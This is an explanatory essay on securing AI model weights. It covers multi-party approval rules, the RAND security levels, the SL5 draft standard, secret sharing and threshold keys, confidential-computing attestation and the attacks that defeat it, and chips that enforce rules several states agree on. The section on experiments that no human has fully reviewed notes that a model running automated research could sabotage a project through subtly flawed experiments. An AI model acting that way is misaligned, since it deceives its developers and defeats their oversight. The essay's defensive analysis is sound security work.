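In a June 2024 post on the security of its research systems, OpenAI said it already required approval from more than one party before employees could access storage containing model weights. An internal service sent each request to the approvers named in a policy, and the permission expired unless someone renewed it. Naming only a few approvers would avoid the problem of letting any colleague approve. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest which narrow set of permissions an employee should request, but the approvers decided whether to grant them.

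Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar controls. Both require someone else's approval and let permissions expire, and neither specifies how it would stop an employee and an approver who collude. Google's book addresses a different failure, in which an outsider controls both approvers' computers.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the research organization METR, turns the code's safety and security chapter into a template for companies. Its security measures include encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them and protecting against insiders. These measures apply only if a model is at least as capable as some model whose weights are already public, because a thief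 would gain little from a weaker one.

Limiting *unmonitored* access is less strict than requiring a second person's approval. A company could let an engineer open the weights alone, record everything she does, and have someone review the record the next day. If she copied the weights before the review, the company would know who did it but could not recover the copy. Two-party approval could be part of a company's protection against insiders, but METR's summary doesn't prescribe it.

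The Code also asks companies to name the attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, yet its ASL-3 standard excludes every insider who can request access to systems that process weights. The company could argue that it meets the requirement because its standard covers basic insiders. That would satisfy the wording of the Code but leave out the employees best placed to steal a model.

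### How much outsiders have checked

Almost everything the public knows about these approval rules comes from the companies that use them. A company's description of a control is better evidence than a promise to introduce it, because employees can contradict a false description and customers or regulators may rely on it. But the description doesn't show how often the control fails.

According to Anthropic, third parties reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls before May 2025 and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several general security certifications that required audits, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. A design review can find a missing rule, but finding an account that bypasses a rule requires testing the running system. Anthropic has not published audit results for the two-party control itself, such as how many requests approvers refused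 or whether testers reached the weights without approval.

Redactions make the descriptions harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic withheld part of its explanation of the two-party rule for public safety reasons. The August report listed ten controls on weights, including two-party approval, with caveats on six of them redacted. According to ai.rud.is, the report does not identify which six. Anthropic has a sound reason for this, since a public list of exceptions would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether the two-party rule has a trivial exception, a serious one or none.

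Anthropic's current policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the company published its risk reports on time without testing any access requests.

The other kind of review is more useful here. Outside experts receive a nearly unredacted risk report and publish their view of its reasoning, including whether the company was right to withhold what it did. The policy requires such a review when a report covers models that have reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. After Anthropic's announcement in November, its future reports are likely to need one. The reviewers could then find out what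 the caveats are, but they would only read about the control, without trying to break it.

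## The RAND security levels and the SL5 standard

Each AI company has written its own approval rules, which makes the rules hard to compare. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides a common scale of five security levels and lists the measures a company would need at each. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for the highest level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together security specialists from AI companies, government and data centres.

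Both documents require several people to approve the most sensitive steps. They also include measures that would block some thefts no matter who approved them.

### Who each level should stop

RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop. The figures below come from definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted when they extended the levels to research know-how.

| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget up to |
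|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

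Insiders rank with criminal groups at level 3 because they start with access, although they have far less money and expertise. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level. The leading states can run level 4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve level 5 operations for a handful of targets.

To choose the measures, RAND asked experts how feasible each attack method it listed was for each class of attacker. It then assigned the defence against each attack to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

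The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which ones improve security most. The levels are therefore good evidence that experts want approval rules, but weak evidence of how much security the rules add. RAND presents the lists as benchmarks that security teams should adapt, and says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

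### Level 3: two people for code, several for a copy

Multi-party authorization first appears at level 3. At least two people must approve every update to sensitive code, including the code that controls access to the weights. The company must also remove every way to bypass this rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct file editing. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause long delays.

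Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires several people to approve each request, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which stay inside the company's access controls. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

Limiting the group to 20 people would achieve little if any two of them could approve a copy. With the illustrative figures used earlier, an attacker would control at least two of the 20 about a quarter of the time. Requiring one of the two to be a particular executive would lower the chance to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95¹⁹), or about 3%, but attackers would then know whom to target.

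Researchers need to work with the weights far more often than they need to copy them. RAND would let up to 50 people use the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 100 could run their own code on a server that holds the weights and returns only a limited amount of output. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number of authorized people to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

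Two conspirators defeat a two-person approval rule altogether, but the limit on output still slows them down. In one of RAND's examples, each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. A dishonest researcher would then need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and two working together would need about 42.

These figures overstate the difficulty of theft, because a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work well when each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16, and a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would shrink the terabyte to about 63 gigabytes, which one researcher could remove in just over five years and ten could remove in about six months. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

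The example quota also exceeds RAND's suggested cap on total output, which is less than 1% of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, the cap is under 10 gigabytes a year, but a single researcher with a quota of one gigabyte a month could take 12. To stay under the cap with 50 researchers, the company would have to limit each to about 17 megabytes a month. Experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits were practical at all.

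### Level 4: a day in which anyone can object

Suppose an attacker has taken over two engineers' laptops. The attacker uses one to propose a change that would leak the weights and the other to approve it. The change now has its two approvals, although neither engineer knows about it.

At level 4, software enforces a waiting period for changes to the code that people and programs use to access the weights. RAND suggests at least 24 hours between proposing a change and finally approving it, so that several people can see the change and block it. The delay adds a veto to the two-person rule, much as the timer on a Minuteman launch command gives other crews time to cancel it.

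A veto becomes more effective as more people see each change. If ten engineers each have a 20% chance of recognizing a malicious change, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real figure will be lower if the engineers rely on each other to read the changes, or if the attacker acts at the start of a holiday.

RAND's physical security measures also protect against two dishonest people working together, who could get past an ordinary two-person rule. Guards and digital systems monitor every route to the machines, so that one or two people cannot reach them without further approval or validation.

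A company must also maintain several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. RAND asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Two approvals don't count as two layers if one login system verifies both approvers, because an attacker who controls that system can supply both approvals.

### Level 5: nobody alone, and no spare key

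At level 5, even fully authorized staff may interact with the system only when other trusted, authorized people are present. The weights stay on a completely isolated network or in special hardware. Several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. RAND also recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and staff who handle sensitive material, since an attacker may threaten people who can't be bribed.

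Under the strictest rule, if staff lose the password or security key that decrypts the weights, the data are gone for good. There is no recovery service and nobody to appeal to.

RAND's reason is that attackers can also use recovery and emergency routes. In some companies, a few people in IT operations or the legal department have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal demands. This access can include every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about it because it bypasses many defences at once and opens material that is hard to reach any other way, and because some of the people who hold it know little about technology and are easier to deceive.

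Emergency routes are also common in systems that enforce multi-party authorization, because engineers sometimes need urgent access when no approver is available. Companies use these routes less often than the normal ones and tend to neglect their security, and an attacker who finds one doesn't need to corrupt any approver.

A company could also destroy a multibillion-dollar model by losing a key. It could reduce this risk by using an M-of-N threshold with spare key holders, which seems compatible with RAND's rule. An attacker would still need M shares, whereas one person might trick a recovery service into handing over the whole key.

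### Removing the power to export

Approval rules divide the power to copy the weights among key holders, but anyone who deceives, bribes or threatens enough of them can still use it. For level 5, RAND therefore describes an alternative in which the machine that runs the model has no function for exporting the weights. No combination of employees could then order a copy, so an attacker would gain nothing by threatening them.

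The idea comes from hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without revealing it. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys this way. A version for AI would keep the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides its data from the machine's owner. Users could only send the model questions or fine-tune it (adjust it with further training). The circuits themselves, protected by a tamperproof case, would enforce these limits.

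RAND judged this far more robust than its other proposals, partly because it depends less on staff following a policy or configuring a system correctly. However, someone authorized to query the model can still misuse its answers. The device must also restrict fine-tuning, because a clever series of requests could otherwise reveal the weights piece by piece.

People would still have to load the weights into the device. If the company can't train the model inside such hardware, it has to train it on an isolated network and load the weights into the device there, so it still needs approval rules until loading is complete. Companies also need to move models between machines as demand changes, but RAND left open whether and how the devices should copy weights to one another. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing device of this kind.

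At that time, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) updates this view for facilities that run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and urges interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping. The evidence so far is a design rather than a working facility, and it doesn't cover the training and research that come before a finished model.

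### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues focus on training and research. Their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more as researchers than as products. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

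Even this schedule may be too slow. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that, on the default path, AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before companies reach level 5. Anthropic's November announcement about its own threshold fits this forecast.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. One control, AC-3(2), requires organizations to enforce dual authorization for commands they select. The draft says companies should select operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. It also requires at least one "custodian" to take part in every dual authorization for an operation on the weights.

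Custodians hold the highest of five vetting grades, called sensitivity levels, which run from SenL-1 to SenL-5. All staff fill in a private version of the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

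The effect of requiring a custodian depends on how many custodians there are and how well the company vets them. In the earlier team of twenty, where any two people can approve an operation, an attacker succeeds with probability 0.26. If three of the twenty are custodians and one of them must take part, the probability falls to about 0.09. If better vetting also cuts each custodian's risk from 0.05 to 0.01, it falls to about 0.02. Legitimate work rarely stops, because all three custodians would have to be away at once.

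The draft lets companies enforce dual authorization through either split knowledge or a software workflow. The workflow is easier to use every day, but split knowledge protects better against an administrator who can rewrite the workflow.

Each set of weights stays in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so even an undetected thief would take impractically long to steal a model. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which the draft acknowledges as a major open question.

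### What the draft borrows from secret and nuclear work

Much of the SL5 draft adapts US rules for classified information. The weights and the network around them sit in "Red Zones", which companies build to the government's specifications for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, and double doors that stop anyone from following an authorized person inside. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and a custodian must continuously escort everyone who is not a custodian, including repair staff and employees in the second-highest grade.

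The requirement for two people's presence closely resembles the no-lone zones around nuclear weapons. RAND's report draws on nuclear practice more explicitly. For people with direct access to the weights at level 4, it recommends a program on a par with the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program, including some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The grades in the SL5 draft also check people before they gain access and for as long as they keep it, though the draft doesn't name the nuclear program.

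The nuclear rules require both people to have a reliability certificate. The SL5 draft is less strict about the second person. Only one of the two approvers of an operation on the weights must be a custodian, and the other may have a lower grade.

Thiergart and colleagues set stricter independence requirements for machines than for people. Where an encrypted connection links two sites, they follow the National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" and require two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's product doesn't expose the data. The draft doesn't require comparable differences between human approvers, who may belong to the same team and report to the same manager. It does repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties, which makes it harder for two people to arrange to collude in advance.

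Under the draft, a company also certifies its own protected rooms, through its chief security officer or a site manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A security officer whose employer needs the building next month may well be more lenient than a government inspector.

### Can a private company vet its custodians?

Thiergart and colleagues call their grades the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company can feasibly achieve, but they doubt that this is strong enough. A company can use only records that private employers may lawfully obtain, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The group also has not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

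Spies can also recruit people who would pass most background checks. RAND points out that recruiters needn't reveal whom they work for and can fit their story to the employee's beliefs. For example, they could tell someone who wants AI to advance more slowly that leaking a file would help slow it down. Even government vetting misses people. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America, worked inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

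The draft presents dual authorization partly as a way to compensate for weak vetting. This works if the two approvers fail independently. In that case, better vetting that halves each person's risk from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the pair's risk from 0.0025 to about 0.0006, a reduction of three quarters. But if the screening systematically misses a certain kind of recruit, both approvers may be people it missed. For example, a story that persuades one idealistic researcher might also persuade a colleague with the same ideals.

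The draft has since changed on this point. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) indicates that what appears to be a working copy of the standard was updated on 4 June 2026 and is still numbered version 0.1. The SL5 Task Force now calls vetting at the highest grades an active area of research and describes two paths. A company could enter a formal partnership with the government, which would investigate the staff and judge the results, or it could use the private grades.

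The SL5 Task Force expects the government path to provide the strongest assurance, but it requires the government's participation and may depend on new laws. RAND also concluded that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put all the level 5 measures in place. Government involvement would give the state a say in who controls access to a private company's models.

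### When two approvals take too long

Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's warning about dual authorization in emergencies but don't say what a company should do about it. Since companies choose which commands need two approvals, they also have to decide which emergencies justify an exception.

The company can avoid much of the problem by letting one person shut down a model or cut a network connection, but requiring two to approve a restart or reconnection. Similarly, a single Minuteman crew can send the command that cancels a launch. The company would then lose time and money in a false alarm or malicious shutdown, but the shutdown wouldn't release the weights.

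Some emergencies require a repair rather than a shutdown. If engineers find attackers exploiting a flaw in the code around the weights, RAND's 24-hour wait delays the fix as well as any sabotage. The safest response is to disconnect the system until the wait ends. RAND explicitly accepts this downtime at level 5 and would keep its security rules in force even while the system is down.

A company can usually tolerate losing a day of research, but a hospital or emergency service that depends on the model may not be able to go a day without it. Emergency response is one of the uses for which RAND recommends its secure data centres. Such users would need a second facility or some other fallback, because a quick way to bypass the approvals would restore the weakness that RAND wanted to remove.

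### Experiments that no human has fully reviewed

Inside a weight enclave, only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run. Researchers can't type commands interactively. These rules would make rapid experimentation very difficult, so Thiergart and colleagues allow code that has not passed full human review to run elsewhere on the isolated network. This is intended particularly for AI-run research, where a model inside the enclave designs an experiment and writes code that then runs outside it, on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges.

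This arrangement protects the weights reasonably well. The experimental code has no direct access to them, the enclave limits how much data can leave, and the surrounding network has no connection to the outside world. Requiring two people to read every experiment would remove much of the speed that makes automated research valuable.

The arrangement does less to protect the research itself. A model could sabotage a project by writing an experiment with a subtle error, without making any copy that needs approval. The results may also contain ideas that are valuable to a rival and short enough for a person to remember. Thiergart and colleagues recognize sabotage by AI as a threat, but leave to later versions any measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. They expect many defences against hostile states to help in the meantime.

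Even inside the enclave, approving each program separately isn't enough. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight. It looks harmless, but someone who runs it often enough can copy the entire model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a "composition attack", in which an attacker combines permitted operations to do something unauthorized. They suggest having the hardware check that operations run in an approved order, or allowing only larger blocks of code whose combined effects the company has verified. It remains uncertain whether either method is practical for the training and research that companies need to do.

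## Splitting the keys to model weights between organizations or states

If every key holder works for the same company, its chief executive can order all of them to approve a request. Researchers and policy analysts have therefore proposed giving some of the keys to outsiders, such as a regulator, another company or a foreign government.

The earlier calculation can include this risk. Suppose each key holder has a 0.05 chance of failing individually, and each organization has a further 0.01 chance of failing as a whole. Two holders in the same company then both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05², or about 0.0125. Requiring a third key holder from the same company lowers this only to about 0.0101, because a bad order from the top still reaches all three. If the company instead gives one of the two keys to an independent regulator, the probability falls to (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)², or about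 0.0035.

### Splitting the number 11

Shamir's method for splitting a key works because two points determine a straight line, while a single point lies on many. Suppose the key to the weights is the number 11, and any two of three holders (the company, a regulator and an outside auditor) should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

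The company picks a slope at random from 0 to 16 and gets 5, so the line is 11 + 5x. Each holder receives the height of the line at a different point.

| Holder | x | 11 + 5x | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Regulator | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| Auditor | 3 | 26 | 9 |

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The company and the regulator can find it by subtracting their shares, which gives a slope of 4 − 16 = −12, or 5 modulo 17. One step back from the company's share is 16 − 5 = 11. The regulator and the auditor also get a slope of 9 − 4 = 5, and two steps back from the regulator's share is 4 − 10 = −6, or 11 modulo 17. The company and the auditor are two steps apart, and their shares differ by 9 − 16 = −7, or 10 modulo 17. Halving that difference gives the same slope of 5, and therefore the same secret, 11.

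From its own share, the regulator knows only that the line has height 4 at x = 2. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 2, and a secret of 1 would fit with a slope of 10. Because 17 is a prime number, each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, and the company was equally likely to pick any of them. The regulator's share therefore doesn't rule out any secret or make one more likely than another, and the same is true of the other two shares. The same argument applies to real keys, which are much larger (a 256-bit key can have 78 digits), and no amount of computing power helps someone with a single share.

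### What the shares leave open

Whoever creates the shares has to do so honestly. In the example, the company knew the secret before splitting it and could keep a copy. It could also give the auditor a 10 instead of a 9. The company and the regulator would still recover 11, but the company and the auditor would get 2, and the regulator and the auditor would get 9. The auditor would appear to hold a valid share but could not combine it with either of the others to recover the secret. Cryptographic methods let holders check whether their shares are consistent without revealing them, but they cannot show that the company deleted its copy of the secret.

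When the two holders combine their shares, they create a complete key on some machine. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key and use it again without anyone's approval.

Deleting the key after decryption doesn't protect the decrypted weights. This is an example of what *Exploring Relevance of Data Privacy Enhancing Tech for AI Gov Use Cases* calls the "copy problem": usually, no technical limit stops people who receive information from sharing it further. Secret sharing therefore suits a backup kept in a vault better than a model that a company runs every day.

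### Decrypting without assembling the key

Threshold decryption lets the holders use their shares without bringing them together. In one common family of encryption methods, decrypting a message involves raising a number R to the power of the secret key, here 11. The company and the regulator can do this jointly because 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. The company raises R to the power 2 × 16, the regulator raises it to the power −4, and a computer multiplies the results to get R²⁸. In these methods, the powers of R repeat, here every 17 steps, so R²⁸ equals R¹¹. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work out the shares from the two results.

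The holders can also generate the key together, so that nobody ever knows all of it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes working code for this, tested by fitting a survival model to lymphoma data. Each site contributes to a joint public key and keeps its own secret share. Every site must supply a partial decryption before anyone can read a result, so one site can block everyone by losing its share or refusing to take part.

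Distributed key generation removes the need to trust whoever creates the shares, but it doesn't stop the weights from being copied once they are decrypted. Using threshold decryption on terabytes of weights would be slow, so a company would normally use it to unlock an ordinary key for the file. The machine that receives this key can then read the weights.

### Releasing the key only to approved code

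The key holders therefore need to know what that machine will do. If it runs a trusted execution environment, they can find out through attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the key holders can check it remotely.

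Suppose the company and the regulator agree on a program that answers users' questions but can't export the weights. Each records the program's digital fingerprint. When a machine loads the program, it sends them a signed measurement of it. If the measurement matches the fingerprint, each holder sends a share of the key, encrypted so that only the protected part of that machine can read it. The program combines the shares there and decrypts the weights. If an engineer has added an export command, the measurement doesn't match and the regulator doesn't send its share.

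The slowdown from protection is now fairly small when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same Nvidia B200 machine with protection on and off. Protection reduced output by about 1–3% with well-configured software, but by 30–40% with standard software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10–13%. On a single older H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% under load.

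Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead and assumed that the protection works. But attackers with physical access to the machine can defeat it. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current processors encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output. TEE.fail uses these repetitions to extract secrets. Fixing this requires new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protection.

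That exclusion is a serious problem for shared control because the company or its cloud provider, which the outside holders want to check, usually has physical access to the machine. *πCreds* (2026) warns that an attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key invalidates the guarantee completely. The attacker could use the key to sign a false measurement for an unprotected computer. Every holder would see the approved fingerprint and send a share, so adding more holders wouldn't help if they all relied on the same signature. The manufacturer is in a similar position because it controls the root of trust that makes the signatures credible.

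*TEE Anchor* proposes that organizations endorse particular machines to supplement the manufacturer's signature. A regulator could also station its own inspector in the server room, which would provide two-person integrity with the second person from outside the company.

### Computing on weights that nobody holds

The holders could avoid the copy problem if no machine ever held the complete weights. Suppose a developer splits the weight 11 into two random parts, 15 and 13, which add up to 11 modulo 17, and gives one part to each of two organizations. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, one organization computes 3 × 15 = 45, or 11 modulo 17, and the other computes 3 × 13 = 39, or 5 modulo 17. Their results add up to 16, which equals 3 × 11 modulo 17, and neither organization has learned the weight.

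This gives each organization a lasting veto, because the model can't answer any question unless both take part. Under ordinary secret sharing, a holder loses control once someone has decrypted the file.

Multiplying by a known number is easy, but a language model also contains steps such as comparisons, which need extra messages and fresh random numbers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made these steps more efficient and ran several language models 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the best previous system of this kind. The system mainly protects the user's input and treats the weights as public unless the operators choose to split them too. It assumes that at most one of the two servers is corrupt, and that even a corrupt server follows the procedure while trying to learn secrets. If both operators collude, they can reconstruct the secret.

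A related technique, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a single server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to run Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards. Processing a prompt of 128 private tokens took 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one chip needs well under a second. The system hides the prompt from the server, but the server can still see the weights.

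*Shared Model Governance* describes both techniques as impractical for large models and proposes an approach that needs less computation, in which each party holds some of the model's parameters in unencrypted form. The security of this approach depends on how hard it is for a party to retrain the missing parameters, which the paper calls the "model completion problem". A party with a lot of computing power and the original training data may be able to do this with much less computation than training a new model would take.

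For the largest models, the realistic choice today is therefore a trusted execution environment in a building that the key holders can inspect.

### A company, a regulator and an ethics committee

The nonprofit OpenMined has proposed sharing control over a model's use in this way. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, its comments to a US government agency, describes a company that loads its model into a trusted execution environment and shares control with a national regulator and an ethics committee. Each of the three applies its own definition of misuse, and a use can go ahead only if at least two approve.

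The regulator and the committee could therefore approve a use that the company opposes. A company that paid hundreds of millions of dollars to train the model would probably demand a veto. If all three parties had a veto, any one of them could block every use, while under the two-of-three rule two of them would have to refuse. Under either rule, a deadlock blocks the proposed use.

OpenMined also imagines thousands of participants voting on each use, or a whole country where any two people could approve a use. It notes that the two-person version would feel like an open model because hardly anyone would be refused. An attacker would need only one accomplice among millions, which is the same problem as in the earlier example where any two of twenty could give approval, but on a much larger scale.

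When OpenMined wrote these comments, most of the components existed but the complete system did not. OpenMined thought the system could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years with enough investment. It has since tested part of the idea with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied code and a secret set of biology questions. Both went into a trusted execution environment, so neither side could see the other's material. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* shows a multi-step process for approving and running such a test. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours.

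The trial showed that a company and a government can agree on a computation and have hardware enforce the agreement. But the agreement applied to only one evaluation and gave the institute no control over the copies of the model that Anthropic used for everything else.

### States that sign the rules for chips

Rival states would want stronger guarantees than a commercial processor offers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI chips that enforce rules several states have agreed on. A sealed enclosure would contain the chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure before inserting anything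 next to the memory.

The guarantee processor could encrypt weights before they leave the device, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. People would decide which devices to approve, but nobody would need to hold a decryption key. States could also configure the chips to require approval from several states before a large new training run.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic version in which every member of a small group of "approvers" must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and the manufacturer would build their public keys into each device. Smaller states could share one approver's position.

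Because every approver has to agree, no state can use the rules against another approver. But the most risk-tolerant approver decides how strict the rules can become. If two of three governments want to ban a dangerous kind of training, the third can block the ban.

Aarne and Petrie also consider requiring k of n votes to change the rules. If a change needs five of seven votes, a state needs three votes to block it alone. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, since the other states could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down chips or models a major state relied on. Dividing a state's votes among several representatives would add little independence, because the state would have an incentive to make them vote together.

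### What happens when the signers disagree

Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, so that every device installs the latest version. If the approvers couldn't agree on new rules by then, the devices would lock. Any approver could therefore shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign. To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules.

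With three approvers, the choice of fraction has these effects:

| Signatures needed to extend old rules | Fewest who can keep old rules in force | Fewest who can make the devices lock |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Three |
| Two | Two | Two |
| Three | Three | One |

Requiring only one state's signature makes a shutdown unlikely, but a state could cheat by publicly signing stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones and continuing to use them in some of its data centres. Requiring two signatures makes this harder, but two states could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third.

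Devices could prove which version of the rules they run, although a state might claim to have lost some chips but use them in a hidden facility. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would make it harder to sign two conflicting versions in secret. They leave the details to further research.

A shutdown would do less harm if expired devices fell back to a permanent basic mode that allowed small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this mode to a bill of rights but expect it to be very hard to build into early devices.

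They also see a possible benefit in vetoes. A state that is behind in AI could use one to make the leader slow down or share its technology, which could reduce the temptation to attack the leader's data centres. But that leverage also gives the state a reason to withhold a signature when it has no safety concern. In the worst case they describe, an approver that has found a way around the lock on its own chips could refuse to renew the rules and disable everyone else's chips.

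A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues estimate that major states would stay if cheating gave them at most a 75% chance of winning an AI race, if uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. In a simplified calculation that values both defeat and catastrophe at zero, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the existing balance, so a state would roughly break even. The result depends heavily on these guesses, and a government that expects an easy victory would cheat.

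### How far the hardware has come

Nobody has yet built chips that could support such an agreement. David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept and co-wrote the report, wanted devices that enforced rules automatically and sent no information to the authorities. According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), they would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary. A year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions would probably need occasional inspections, which require a register of each device's owner and location. They also found that a chip can't detect a user's intentions. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

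States would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. This is useful against a state that needs many chips to train a forbidden model. But a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model's weights, and that device would have only a 0.1% chance of being tested. Assigning devices to customers at random would help, because the thief could not choose who received the compromised one.

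*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists these guarantees, along with hardware licences and off-switches, among the mechanisms that need research and development. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout each chip and suggests that several independent bodies might have to approve the chip's use. Such chips would take years to design and manufacture, and replacing existing chips would take longer.

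In *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a signed licence gives a device a limited budget of computation, and the device stops when the budget is used up or the licence expires. Whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. The key could belong to a regulator or an escrow agent, or stakeholder representatives could share it under a threshold scheme.

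### Encrypting a model before anyone has a copy

A developer normally has the unencrypted weights before any outside key holder is involved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but could not use it outside approved environments until an oversight body issued a key. In a more advanced version, several parties would have to authorize the release together. The developer would be in a similar position to soldiers who guard a nuclear weapon but don't have the code to unlock it.

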